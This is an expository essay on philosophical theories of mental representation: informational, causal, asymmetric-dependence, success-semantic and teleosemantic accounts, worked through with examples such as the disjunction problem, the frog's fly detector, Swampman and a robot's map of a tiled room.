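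Information in this sense exists whether or not anyone reads it, like the information in Aquinas's animal tracks. But it differs from the content of a belief in two ways. First, it can't be false, because no signal carries the information that there is a dog unless there is one. Second, a signal never carries just one piece of information. If it carries the information that a figure is a square, it also carries the information that the figure is a rectangle, and that it is a square or a circle.

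### The disjunction problem

Suppose that an animal has an internal state that we would like to say represents dogs. Dogs are in view 10% of the time and horses at dusk 2% of the time, never together. The state fires for 90% of the dogs and 90% of the horses at dusk, and for nothing else. It therefore fires 10.8% of the time:

P(firing) = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108

Dogs account for 0.09 of this, so the probability of a dog given that the state is firing is 0.09 / 0.108, or about 0.83. On Dretske's definition, the firing doesn't carry the information that there is a dog, but it does carry the information that there is a dog *or a horse at dusk*, because the probability of that is 1. If a state's content were just the information it carries, this state would mean "dog or horse at dusk", and a horse at dusk would make it fire correctly. Error would be impossible by definition, as it was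 for Karl and his "Hund". Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the *disjunction problem* (a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it). Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that it applies equally to AI models, because a correlation between a model's internal state and some feature of the world doesn't fix what the state represents.

If we weakened the definition to require only that the firing make a dog more probable, far too many things would count as represented. The firing raises the probability of a dog from 0.10 to 0.83, but it also raises the probability of a horse at dusk from 0.02 to 0.17. As Artiga and Sebastián point out, activity in the light-sensitive cells of your eyes makes it more probable that it is sunny, that you are awake and that the shops are open.

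A more promising idea is to compare the candidates and choose the strongest connection. Marius Usher did this in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), using *mutual information*, a measure from the mathematical theory of communication. For two particular events, the *pointwise* mutual information measures how much more probable each makes the other. For dogs and our state it is:

log₂ [P(firing | dog) / P(firing)] = log₂ (0.9 / 0.108) = 3.06 bits

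On Usher's proposal, a state represents the thing with which it shares the most information, provided that no other state shares more with that thing. The proviso prevents a state that responds to mammals in general from representing dogs when the animal also has a better dog detector. Here are the three candidates for our state:

| Candidate | How often present | P(firing given candidate) | P(candidate given firing) | Pointwise mutual information |
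|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 3.06 bits |
| Horse at dusk | 2% | 0.90 | 0.17 | 3.06 bits |
| Dog or horse at dusk | 12% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 3.06 bits |

The candidates tie, so the measure gives no reason to prefer "dog". Ordinary mutual information, which averages over the times when the state fires and the times when it doesn't, is higher for the wrong answer, "dog or horse at dusk" (0.44 bits), than for "dog" (0.32 bits).

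The pointwise tie would disappear if horses triggered the state less reliably. Suppose the state fired for only 30% of the horses at dusk. The probability of firing given "dog or horse at dusk" would then be 0.80, the average of the probabilities for dogs and horses, weighted by how common each is. Dogs would have the highest probability, 0.90, so firing for a horse would count as an error. Usher's theory therefore allows mistakes, as long as the thing mistaken for a dog triggers the state less reliably than dogs do.

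Artiga and Sebastián argue that this condition can fail in nature. Predators avoid the dronefly, a harmless insect, because it looks like a honeybee. Suppose a predator's "bee" state fires for 60% of bees and 60% of droneflies, and droneflies make up 60% of the insects it meets. Six out of ten firings are then false alarms, and Usher's measure gives bees and droneflies the same score. The measure could even favour the dronefly. Once mimics are common, predators benefit from risking an attack on anything that looks like a bee, so bees might evolve to look less like the usual pattern and trigger the state less often than droneflies do.

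Artiga and Sebastián conclude that the predator's state must mean something like "bee" or "dangerous animal". This seems the better explanation, because if the state represented droneflies, as the result implies, it would be hard to see why the predator refuses a harmless meal. But the explanation depends on what the state makes the predator do, not on what triggers it.

### Learning, normal conditions and natural kinds

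Dretske knew that information could not be false, and tried to allow for error by looking at how a state develops. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, correcting the child's mistakes, until a structure in the child's head responds consistently to birds. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, summarise the theory as the claim that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of the learning period. If an aeroplane later triggers the structure and the child calls out "bird", the child is mistaken.

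Dretske considers one complication himself. All water contains oxygen atoms, so a child who learns to recognise water receives information about oxygen every time. He asks why the child doesn't acquire the concept of oxygen, and answers that we can test the child on rust or air, which contain oxygen but aren't water. If the child doesn't respond to them, the child has not become sensitive to oxygen.

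Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, since people go on refining their concepts. He also asked what would have happened if the confusing animal had turned up during training. Suppose our animal learnt about dogs in daylight. If a horse had walked past at dusk on the last day, it would have triggered the state, so we could equally say that the animal had learnt to detect anything that is either a dog or a horse at dusk, and just hadn't met the horses yet. Dretske's own test seems to support this, since the horse should show what the animal is sensitive to if rust shows what the child is not sensitive to. One could reply that the teacher meant the animal to learn about dogs, but this would make the content of its state depend on the teacher's intentions, and therefore on intentionality from elsewhere.

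Stampe appealed to normal conditions. A tree usually adds one ring a year, so we can say that twelve rings mean twelve years, even though a tree may add none in a terrible season. Similarly, perhaps a state represents what causes it under normal conditions, which for sight include good light. This deals with the horse, but Fodor asked why the state should not mean "dog in good light" instead of "dog". He also asked why a state that means "dog" in good light should keep that meaning in bad light, when it could mean "dog" by day and "dog or horse" at dusk. It is also unclear why dusk, which comes every evening, should count as abnormal. It would be circular to answer that dusk is abnormal because the state misrepresents things then.

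Robert Rupert proposed in 1999 that we compare only *natural kinds*, such as species and chemical substances. "Horse" is a natural kind, but "horse at dusk" is not. Suppose horses are also in view in good light 8% of the time, and the state never fires for them in those conditions. It fires for 90% of dogs but only 18% of all horses, so it represents dogs. This solves the example neatly, but the result depends as much on the restriction to natural kinds as on the causal connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different problem, that a question can be a more effective cause than the thing itself. A small child may think of pigs almost every time someone asks "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?", but often fail to recognise an actual pig.

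### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was to ask which causal links depend on which. The horse triggers the state only because it looks like a dog and dogs trigger the state, whereas dogs would trigger it even if horses didn't. He called this *asymmetric dependence*. Simplifying slightly, a state represents dogs if:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, and dogs would still cause it if the other thing did not.
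3. This dependence holds now, and is not just a matter of how the links came about.

We can apply the second condition by imagining changes. If dogs stopped triggering the animal's state, horses at dusk would stop triggering it too, because nothing else connects horses to that state. If the animal's eyesight improved so that it no longer mistook horses for dogs, dogs would still trigger the state. The horse link therefore depends on the dog link, and not the reverse. The same reasoning covers the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?", which makes people think of dogs even though they aren't mistaking anything for a dog. The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs, which came to salivate at a bell only because they already salivated at food, even though salivation doesn't mean food.

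The theory explains how horses can regularly cause a state without being part of what the state represents, however often the mistake occurs. The state could still represent dogs even if most of the animals that triggered it were horses.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that if the state is a pattern of firing neurons, an electrode or a drug could presumably produce it even if dogs had no effect on it. The second condition would then fail for almost every state in the brain. Fodor's conditions don't exclude causes that bypass the senses. One could add that restriction, but the question about Fido shows that some legitimate causes are not perceptions of the thing.

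Adams and Aizawa also discuss the case of jade. People once used "jade" for both jadeite and nephrite, which they could not tell apart even by chemical tests. Any change that stopped jadeite from triggering the thought would have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa. Because the dependence runs both ways, on Fodor's theory the thought was about neither mineral. It wasn't about jade either, because the link from jade to the thought also depended on the links from the two minerals.

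A deeper objection is that asymmetric dependence presupposes what it is meant to explain. On this account, a fox or a horse affects certain neurons only because dogs do. The natural explanation is that the neurons represent dogs, and that the animal mistakes the fox or horse for one. But this explanation relies on what the neurons represent, which the dependence was supposed to explain.

A defender could try to answer without mentioning meaning. Perhaps the state responds to a shape that dogs have in all lights and horses only at dusk. Whether the dependence is asymmetric then depends on how we imagine changing the detector. Sharpening it would exclude only the horses, but retuning it to the horse's silhouette would exclude only the dogs. Fodor needs a reason to treat the second change as more remote than the first, and the figures in our example, 90% for both animals, don't provide one.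 *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* makes a related demand, that we check whether actual causal laws depend on one another as the theory requires, and not just consider imaginary cases in which they do. The objection doesn't rule out a suitable asymmetry, but until someone explains where it comes from, Fodor has described what a solution would look like without quite giving one.

### The distance problem

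A dog affects the brain only through a chain of causes. It reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the retina sends signals to the brain. Even if we could exclude the horse, we would still need to explain why the state represents the dog and not the light or the image. Philosophers call this the *distance problem*, or the distality problem.

Comparing probabilities gives the wrong answer here. Suppose our state fires whenever a certain type of image falls on the retina, and dogs in view produce such an image 90% of the time. The probability of firing is 0.9 given a dog and 1 given the image. Pointwise mutual information is also higher for the image, at 3.21 bits compared with 3.06 for the dog. We should expect this, because dogs trigger the state only through the image and sometimes fail to produce it.

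Comparing averages solved the disjunction problem when horses were less effective than dogs, but here the comparison counts against dogs. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* shows that the difficulty is quite general. It examines eight theories that rely only on causes and probabilities, together with 240 combinations of them. Some could handle the disjunction problem and some the distance problem, but none could handle both. This result gives philosophers a good reason to look for something to add to probabilities, though it doesn't refute causal theories that already include something more.

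Asymmetric dependence also has trouble making the state represent dogs. If dogs triggered the state through only one type of image, cutting the link between that image and the state would stop dogs from triggering it. Changing what dogs look like would also stop them, but the image would still trigger the state. The dog's link therefore depends on the image's link and not the reverse, so the state would represent the image. Real dogs produce countless images, as well as barks and smells, so cutting the link from one image would leave dogs able to trigger the state through the rest. But the state still wouldn't represent dogs. If we changed how dogs look, sound and smell, the old images and sounds would still trigger the state, so their links don't depend on the dog's. On Fodor's conditions, the state would then represent nothing.

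The variety of images nevertheless suggests an answer. When a friend walks away from you, their image on your retina shrinks, but they don't appear to shrink. Psychologists call this *constancy*, which involves processes that keep a perception the same while the stimulation changes. Peter Schulte proposed in 2018 that a perceptual state can represent a distant object only if a constancy mechanism produces the state, and he added two conditions. This would explain why the state represents the dog and not any particular image. But the state might still represent a long disjunction of all the images that trigger it, so the disjunction problem returns. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that Schulte's answer to a disjunction problem, a condition of "naturalness", is ad hoc. It also objects that the core of his theory is a narrower version of one Dretske published in 1986,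 and that Schulte doesn't argue for the narrowing.

### Things that cannot trigger a thought

In the examples so far, the dog has been in front of the animal, but people also think about dogs when none are around. A causal theorist can explain this by appealing to learning history. Dretske compares a concept to the blue ink on a map, which means water because of its role in making and using maps, even where a careless mapmaker has put it on dry land. Similarly, past encounters with dogs could fix what a concept represents, and a person could then use the concept when no dog is present. This reply depends on a good account of learning, so Fodor's objections to the learning period apply to it too.

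Beliefs about the future are harder to explain, because tomorrow's rain can't cause today's belief that it will rain. Roche and Sober note that causal theories exclude such beliefs from the start, and they limit their discussion to perceptual beliefs. Dretske's notion of information is slightly more flexible, since a barometer can carry information about the coming weather because both depend on the present state of the atmosphere. But many beliefs about the future don't depend on present signs in this way, and someone can expect rain for no good reason. The more general reply is that beliefs about the future combine concepts acquired in the past, such as the concept of rain and the concept of one day following another.

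Combination may also explain thoughts about things that don't exist. There are no unicorns to trigger thoughts of unicorns, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply on which such a thought consists of representations of a horse, a horn and the relation of having. Each of these could have its own causal connection to the world. Another reply is that, by law, unicorns would cause thoughts of unicorns if they existed. This works less well for Vulcan, a planet that nineteenth-century astronomers wrongly believed to orbit closer to the Sun than Mercury, because laws connect properties and Vulcan was supposed to be an individual. Combination seems better here, since astronomers could describe the planet they were looking for.

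Theories that identify a state's content with its reliable cause have more trouble with simple concepts that nothing fits. Angela Mendelovici imagines a state that represents objects as *intrinsically* heavy, meaning heavy in themselves, wherever they are. Nothing is heavy in that way, because weight depends on gravity, but things that are hard to lift on Earth reliably trigger the state. Someone who relied on it might expect a block of lead to be just as hard to lift on the Moon. To explain this expectation, we have to say that the state misrepresents the block every time. These theories would say that it correctly represents whatever property of the block triggers it on Earth, which leaves the mistake about the Moon unexplained. Mendelovici needs only the possibility of such a state, though some philosophers think that our experiences of colour are an actual example.

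Numbers and logical operations can't cause anything, so addition can't trigger a thought of addition the way a dog triggers a thought of a dog. Many causal theorists respond that their conditions are sufficient for content but not necessary. A state that meets them represents its cause, while other states may get their content differently. One suggestion is that "plus" and "not" get their content from their relations to other thoughts. Thinking of addition would then roughly consist in being disposed to go from 7 and 5 to 12, and from other pairs of numbers to their sums.

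## Use, function and the possibility of error

If thinking of addition consists in being disposed to go from 7 and 5 to 12, the thought gets its content from what it leads to, not from what triggers it. Frank Ramsey suggested something similar about beliefs in 1927. His example was a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar. Ramsey proposed that we might call this refusal a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, because refusing is useful only if they are. The belief is true if the caterpillars are poisonous; otherwise it is false, and the chicken merely misses a meal.

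### Success semantics

In 1990, J. T. Whyte turned Ramsey's remark into a general theory, now known as *success semantics*. On his version, a belief combines with the thinker's desires to cause actions, and its truth condition is whatever guarantees that those actions will fulfil those desires. Suppose a hungry person goes to the fridge because of one of their beliefs. They will get what they want if there is food in the fridge, so that is what they believe.

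Whyte's condition covers every desire that might combine with the belief, which makes the content more specific. A hungry person who acts on the belief that there is cheese in the fridge will succeed if there is anything edible there. But someone who acts on the same belief because they want to make a fondue will succeed only if there is cheese.

This helps with several cases that were hard for causal theories. Tomorrow's rain can determine whether packing an umbrella today was worthwhile. The distance problem also looks easier, because the hungry person needs food in the fridge, not an image of a fridge on the retina. And the belief that there is food in the fridge can be false, because somebody may have eaten it.

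However, no action depends on one belief alone. The hungry person also believes that the fridge is in the kitchen and that they can walk there. David Papineau, who defends a version of the theory, answers that the success condition belongs first to the whole set of beliefs behind an action. We can then work out what a single belief contributes by comparing the sets that contain it. The belief about the food might also lead someone to skip the shops, and the belief about the kitchen might lead them to look there for a spoon.

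Even a set of true beliefs may not guarantee success. If there were no oxygen in the kitchen, the person would not get to eat, and they probably have no belief about the oxygen. Success semantics therefore seems to imply, implausibly, that every failed action results from a false belief. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* replies that this need not demand too much of belief, because most of the relevant beliefs are implicit. The person has never considered the oxygen, but if they formed the belief that there was enough, their experience of acting would justify it. Bence Nanay instead restricts the theory to the simple mental states that immediately precede an action. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) argues that both revisions leave problems unsolved. The theory was supposed to tell us what a particular state of the thinker is about, but an implicit belief may not correspond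 to any particular state.

*Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) describes a case in which the condition for an action's success is the wrong content for the belief behind it. Ida is 50% confident that a claim is true. Someone offers her a bet that pays $500 if the claim is false and costs her nothing otherwise, and she accepts because she wants the money. Her action succeeds if the claim is false, but her partial belief is that it is true. A defender of success semantics could consider instead what Ida would do if she were certain of the claim, when the bet would not appeal to her.

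The theory also takes the content of desires for granted. Papineau explains desires first, saying that a desire's content is the effect it has the biological purpose of producing. The desire for food is about food because past desires of this kind led people to eat, and selection favoured the ability to form them for that reason. This explanation is harder to apply to John's desire to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, since nobody's ancestors did that. Papineau could reply that the concepts in John's desire get their content from simpler beliefs and desires, and that John has combined them in a new way. The desire for food also poses a problem, because it leads to digestion and to surviving long enough to have children, and selection favoured it for those effects too. Papineau later proposed a rule for identifying the desire's own specific contribution, but philosophers disagree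 about whether it works.

### Biological functions

Papineau's proposal is a form of *teleosemantics*, which holds that content depends on biological functions or something like them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of the pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin. A damaged gland still has this function even if it can't secrete any. Functions are useful to a theory of content because they allow for this kind of failure. Saying that the gland is "supposed" to secrete melatonin describes the gland without claiming that it has an obligation.

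Most defenders hold an *etiological* theory, on which a thing's function is, roughly, whatever earlier things of its type did that caused selection to favour them. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. The selection has to be fairly recent, because penguin flippers evolved from wings but no longer have the function of flight.

### What the frog represents

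The standard test case is a frog that darts its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Its visual system produces an internal signal, and motor mechanisms respond by shooting out the tongue. In the frog's natural surroundings, enough of these things are flies to keep it fed, but the frog will also snap at a dark pellet that rolls past.

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from the mechanisms that use a signal, which she calls its *consumers*. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. The dive wastes energy unless there is danger nearby, so the slap means that there is danger here and now. On this theory, the frog's prey-catching mechanism is for getting food, because that is how such mechanisms helped the frog's ancestors. They could help in this way only when the signal corresponded to frog food, so that is what the signal represents. It doesn't represent the image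 on the retina or the light that produced it, because neither of these fed the frog's ancestors.

Millikan doesn't require the signal to be reliable, only to have been right often enough to explain why frogs still have the mechanism. Her theory therefore gives the sensible result that the predator's "bee" state represents bees, even though it fired more often for harmless droneflies, because avoiding droneflies didn't benefit the predator's ancestors.

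Karen Neander looks at what the visual system evolved to respond to. For a system to respond to something, in her sense, is for that thing to cause the system to do something else. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, but nutritional value has no effect on it. Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity to nutrition that no frog had. Neander concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. Their theories disagree about the pellet:

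| What the frog snaps at | Millikan: frog food | Neander: something small, dark and moving |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct |
| A dark pellet that rolls past | Error | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand, after damage to the frog's brain | Error | Error |

The light from the fly also causes the signal, so Neander has to explain why the signal doesn't represent the light. She adds a condition that rules out the light, because the system evolved to respond to the light as a means of responding to the moving thing, and not the other way round. This condition resembles Fodor's asymmetric dependence, but she uses evolutionary history to explain the asymmetry, which Fodor left unexplained. Some critics doubt whether the condition fits the rest of her theory.

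Millikan's theory risks making contents too specific. Snapping at a fly does a frog no good if the fly carries a disease or a crow is nearby, so perhaps the frog's visual signal means "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system would have to be sensitive to something carrying information about infections and crows, and it isn't. But this reply makes content depend partly on what the system can detect, which brings her view closer to Neander's.

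Paul Pietroski imagined an animal called the kimu to challenge Millikan's theory. Kimus were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or some red flowers. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around. Yet if somebody planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimus would eagerly approach it, and they might not recognise a snorf standing in front of them. It seems much more natural to say that the state represents red, as Neander's theory implies.

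Millikan accepts the consequence. She argues that we have to distinguish what a state represents from what causes it, because otherwise a tortoise, which can't see that something is nutritious, could never think that there was food in a certain direction. This is a fair point about the tortoise, and Neander still needs an account of thoughts about food, since she offered her theory only for perception. For the frog's vision, Neander's answer seems more useful to a scientist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mainstream theories hold that vision represents an object's surface features before it represents anything deeper, and Millikan's theory can leave out the surface features.

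### Fly, food or dark speck

Jerry Fodor doubted that natural selection could settle what the frog's detector represents. He argued that if all the flies around the frog are small, dark, moving things, and all the small, dark, moving things are flies, then snapping at one is exactly as adaptive as snapping at the other. We could describe the detector as having either function, and if its content depends on which description we choose, it depends on us.

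Both theories have an answer to this version, because two properties that always occur together can still differ in what they cause. Only the darkness affects the frog's eye, and only the nutrition keeps the frog alive. This shows that each theory picks out one property, but not which theory is right. The detector responded to dark specks, which helped frogs catch them, and catching them provided food, which helped the frogs survive. Selection favoured the detector for all of these effects. The history therefore contains both the early step that Neander uses to fix content and the later step that Millikan uses.

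Other philosophers have proposed compromises. Nicholas Agar thinks that the signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez thinks it means "fly", because membership of a natural kind explains why the other properties so often occur together. Karl Bergman argues that there may be no precise answer, but that this is tolerable because it is like ordinary vagueness. It would be less tolerable in people, who can believe that there is a fly in the room without believing that there is food there. Bergman thinks there are good reasons to expect human beliefs to be more determinate. Egan is more pessimistic, writing in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* that no informational or teleological theory on offer picks out contents as fine-grained and determinate as those we assume mental representations have.

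### How learning recruits an indicator

Dretske came to think that functions could repair his theory of information. He looked for a natural case of error in certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that pull them down towards mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. This is a mistake only if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working perfectly. In 1986 Dretske concluded that a creature has determinate contents only if it can learn an open-ended number of ways to detect the same distant thing.

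In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske also used learning to show how content could help explain what an animal does. He distinguished two kinds of cause, which he later illustrated with a computer in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004). Moving the mouse is the *triggering cause* of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are *structuring causes* because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect.

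Take the animal whose state fires for dogs, and suppose that at first the firing has no effect on its behaviour. Dretske's account would go roughly like this:

1. The state *indicates* dogs, meaning that its firing carries the information that there is a dog.
2. Dogs bite the animal when it stays where it is, and running away works.
3. Learning connects the state to running, and does so because the state indicates dogs.
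4. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating dogs.

From then on, the state's firing is the triggering cause of running. The fact that it indicated dogs is a structuring cause because it explains why the firing makes the animal run rather than sit down. The state keeps its function even when a horse triggers it, so it can now be wrong.

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) argues that this account can't both give a state a determinate content and leave enough room for error. If a state must correlate perfectly with dogs to indicate them, only dogs can have triggered it while the animal was learning, but animals make mistakes as they learn. If a weaker correlation is enough, there are too many candidates for the state's content. A state that guides a bird's pecking may indicate houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks, each to some degree, and rewards depend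 partly on each of them.

Buckner himself suggests looking forwards. When an animal's predictions fail, it adjusts its representations, and over time they track certain things better. On his theory, a state represents whatever this process tends to make it track better. Suppose the animal runs from a shape at dusk, hears it neigh, and becomes less likely to make the same mistake again. Its corrections are unfinished, but they are making the state respond more reliably to dogs and less to horses. This gives a good reason to exclude the horse, and one that comes from the animal itself rather than from a teacher. It doesn't help with the frog, which learns too inflexibly. Buckner regards content based on correction as just one kind, and suggests that simpler kinds may come from natural selection or basic conditioning.

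### Tasks and three ways to acquire them

Shea also allows for several kinds of content, but he brings evolution and learning together under the idea of a task. He begins with outcomes that a system produces *robustly*, meaning in response to different inputs and under different conditions. For example, a squirrel raiding a bird feeder still gets to the nuts after a gust of wind or a fall. A ball that shakes itself may always end up at the bottom of a crater, but Shea wouldn't count this as robust in his sense because the ball doesn't respond to any input.

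The outcome must also be *stabilised*, meaning that the system produces it now partly because it was produced in the past. Three processes can stabilise an outcome.

- *Natural selection.* Ancestors that produced the outcome left more descendants.
- *Persistence of the individual.* An *E. coli* bacterium swims straight until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, and then tumbles into a random new direction. Its past tumbles took it away from poisons, so they help to explain why it is still alive and still tumbling.
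- *Learning from feedback.* In one experiment, people gained points for touching one circle on a screen and lost points for touching another that overlapped it. They learnt to aim mainly at the part that earned the most.

All three processes often work together. A mountain chickadee returns to food it has hidden because this habit helped its ancestors, has kept the bird itself alive, and has brought it rewards. Shea lists them separately because a general formula, such as "it exists because of what it does", would cover too much. A leaking gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the hose's function.

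Shea calls an outcome a *task function* if it is both robust and stabilised. Deliberate design can replace stabilisation, but the task then depends on what the designer intended, and Shea leaves design out of his account of original content.

A simplified version of one of his examples shows how a task makes error possible. A device rolls along a track that has a charging point at 10 metres. It has a register *r* that tracks its position, a register *t* that sets its target, and wheels that respond to the difference:

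δ = t − r

At first, *t* changes at random. Eventually the device happens to stop at the charging point, and recharging fixes *t* at 10. If the device then starts from 4 metres, δ is 6, so it rolls forwards until it reaches 10 metres, where δ is 0 and it stops. Reaching the charging point has become its task through learning. If a fault then makes *r* read 2 metres too high, the device will stop at 8 metres and run out of power. We can explain this failure by saying that *r* misrepresented the device's position. Before the first recharge, stopping at 8 metres would not have been a failure, because the device had no task.

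The three processes can also conflict. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, and so acquire a task that does nothing for its survival. Shea accepts that such a rat has representations, but thinks explaining behaviour in terms of content is most useful when the processes agree.

Some critics think the account applies to too many things. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but a plant that also responds to light may. Tyler Burge objects to teleosemantic theories in general, arguing that attributing representations to plants and bacteria explains nothing about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also asks whether Shea shares Millikan's problem of overly specific contents, since he too ties content to the success of behaviour.

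### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and chats about philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But he has no ancestors and has never learnt anything. On an etiological theory, his eyes have no function and his brain states are not about anything, so he doesn't believe that he is talking to a friend, or even that someone is in front of him. Many people find this hard to believe. Landau and Keren point out that the case is especially relevant to AI systems, because they did not evolve either.

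Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about Swampman are mistaken. In 1700 people could easily have imagined water that was not H₂O, although no such water could exist. Similarly, if having a certain history is what makes a state intentional, we can imagine a Swampman with beliefs, but there could not be one. Neander adds that in nature anything so intricately organised is the product of selection, so we naturally assume that Swampman's eyes have functions too. But the analogy with water helps only if we already have good reason to think that intentionality is historical, and there is no agreement about what content is comparable to the agreement that water is H₂O.

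Papineau instead allows that Swampman might have beliefs, but says that teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that this gives up the aim of explaining what intentionality consists in. If there could be intentional states without any history of selection, having such a history can't be what makes a state intentional.

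Another option is to define functions without reference to the past. Nanay proposes that a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman would then have functions straight away. Shea objects that almost any behaviour would be beneficial in some circumstances, so without a history to determine which circumstances matter, there would be far too many functions.

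Shea denies content to Swampman only at the beginning. He imagines two macaques that appear by chance. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. At first, neither is getting anything right or wrong, because neither has a task. After a while, reaching for grapes has fed the first macaque and learning has reinforced the habit, so it now has a task at which it can fail. This concedes much less than saying that Swampman would have no thoughts even after a long life. Shea's view still implies that Swampman has no beliefs during his first conversation, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks he is conscious from the start. If something seems red to him, that already looks like an intentional state. Defenders of teleosemantics have to deny either that he is conscious or that consciousness requires intentionality.

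### Whether history can explain present behaviour

Swampman also raises a doubt about whether content can explain behaviour. He does everything Davidson would have done, so it is hard to see how Davidson's history could make a difference to what Davidson does. In a passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, Dretske illustrates this worry with a brick that was made in Hoboken, a fact that is irrelevant to why it broke a window. If a state's content depends on where the state came from, the content may be just as irrelevant to behaviour.

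Dretske answers by appealing to structuring causes. Biological events trigger the behaviour, but facts about representation explain why those events produce that behaviour. Our animal runs when the state fires because the state indicated dogs in the past, whereas an accidental duplicate would run for no such reason. The brick's origin doesn't explain anything of this kind.

*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common complaint that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a certain type of movement, but not how content contributes each time a particular state causes a particular movement. The paper proposes extending his account to cover these individual cases. Another problem is that the state's function, and therefore its content, came too late to explain why the state was connected to running. Learning made that connection because the state already indicated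 dogs, and the state acquired its function only as a result.

Shea instead uses the history to explain why the device on the track has a disposition to reach the charging point. The device gets there because *r* now matches its position and the wheels respond to δ. A copy that came together by accident would reach the same point in the same way. Shea claims that the past determines which outcomes count as successes, while the present match between *r* and the device's position explains why it succeeds this time. This seems a better answer to the brick example than Dretske's, because the history doesn't have to cause the wheels' present movement.

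## How structure and causal links work together

Shea's device reaches its charging point partly because its register *r* has causal links to the wheels, and partly because the order of the values in *r* matches the order of places along the track. What each contributes is easier to see in the case of a robot in a two-dimensional room.

### The robot's grid

Suppose a square room has 16 floor tiles in four rows of four, and a robot has 16 unlabelled memory cells linked in the same pattern. The robot plans by following links from cell to cell, and each link corresponds to a step between two tiles that share an edge. In how many ways can we pair cells with tiles so that the cells form an accurate map of the floor?

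If any relation among the tiles counts, every pairing of cells with tiles works, for the reason Newman gave. The first cell can be paired with any of 16 tiles, the next with any of the remaining 15, and so on, which gives 16!, or about 20 trillion, pairings. If only adjacency counts, 8 pairings work, one for each of the rotations and reflections that left the place cells ambiguous.

Suppose we put a magnetic tag under one corner tile and give the robot a sensor that switches on one corner cell whenever the robot rolls over the tag. Two pairings remain, and they are mirror images of each other across the diagonal from that corner. A second tag anywhere off that diagonal, linked to its own cell in the same way, leaves only one pairing.

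| What we hold fixed | Pairings left |
|---|---|
| The number of cells | 16!, about 2 × 10¹³ |
| Adjacency | 8 |
| Adjacency and one tagged corner | 2 |
| Adjacency, the corner and a second tag off its diagonal | 1 |

The links determine what layout the grid represents, for example one in which the far corner is six steps away. The tags determine which floor must have that layout for the grid to be accurate. If the room next door has an identical floor, the grid matches both perfectly, and adding detail wouldn't single out one room as long as the two were alike. The grid is a map of the room with the tags because those tags switch on its cells.

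We need both structure and causal links to explain an error. Suppose somebody pushes a bookcase between two neighbouring tiles, and the robot plans a route through it and gets stuck. The grid still matches the room next door, which has no bookcase, so if matching were all that mattered, the grid could count as an accurate representation of that room. It is wrong about this room because of the tags, and wrong about the way between those two tiles in particular because of the link between their two cells.

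The roles of structure and causal links overlap. Fourteen of the cells have no tag, but each stands for a particular tile because of its position in the grid, so structure helps to fix reference too. Causal links also helped reduce the 20 trillion pairings to 8, because adjacency is the relation that matters only if the robot's wheels carry it to the next tile when it follows a link. This is an example of Shea's requirement that the system exploit the correspondence.

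### Sellars on picturing

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars combined structure and causal links in the mid-twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* credits him with the first explicit *functionalist* treatment of intentional states, in which a state's role in a larger system determines what it is about. He described this role in terms of moves. Some go from the world into language, as when a driver sees a traffic light and thinks "The light is red." Others stay within language, as when the driver infers "I should stop." Others go from language to action, as when the driver thinks "I'll brake now" and brakes.

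The moves within language form a structure, and the moves into and out of language connect that structure to the driver's surroundings. In a 1950 essay that Sachs discusses in *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons*, Sellars called learned habits of response "the basic tie" between people's rule-governed use of symbols and their environment.

Sellars later distinguished *signifying* from *picturing*. To say what a word signifies is to classify it by its role. For example, the French "rouge" signifies what English speakers mean by "red" because the two words play the same role. Picturing is a relation between physical things. A system of inscriptions or brain states pictures an environment when its parts correspond to the environment's parts, as the robot's cells correspond to the tiles. Sachs connects this idea with the psychologist Edward Tolman's 1948 argument that rats find their way through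 mazes with map-like models that they test and revise.

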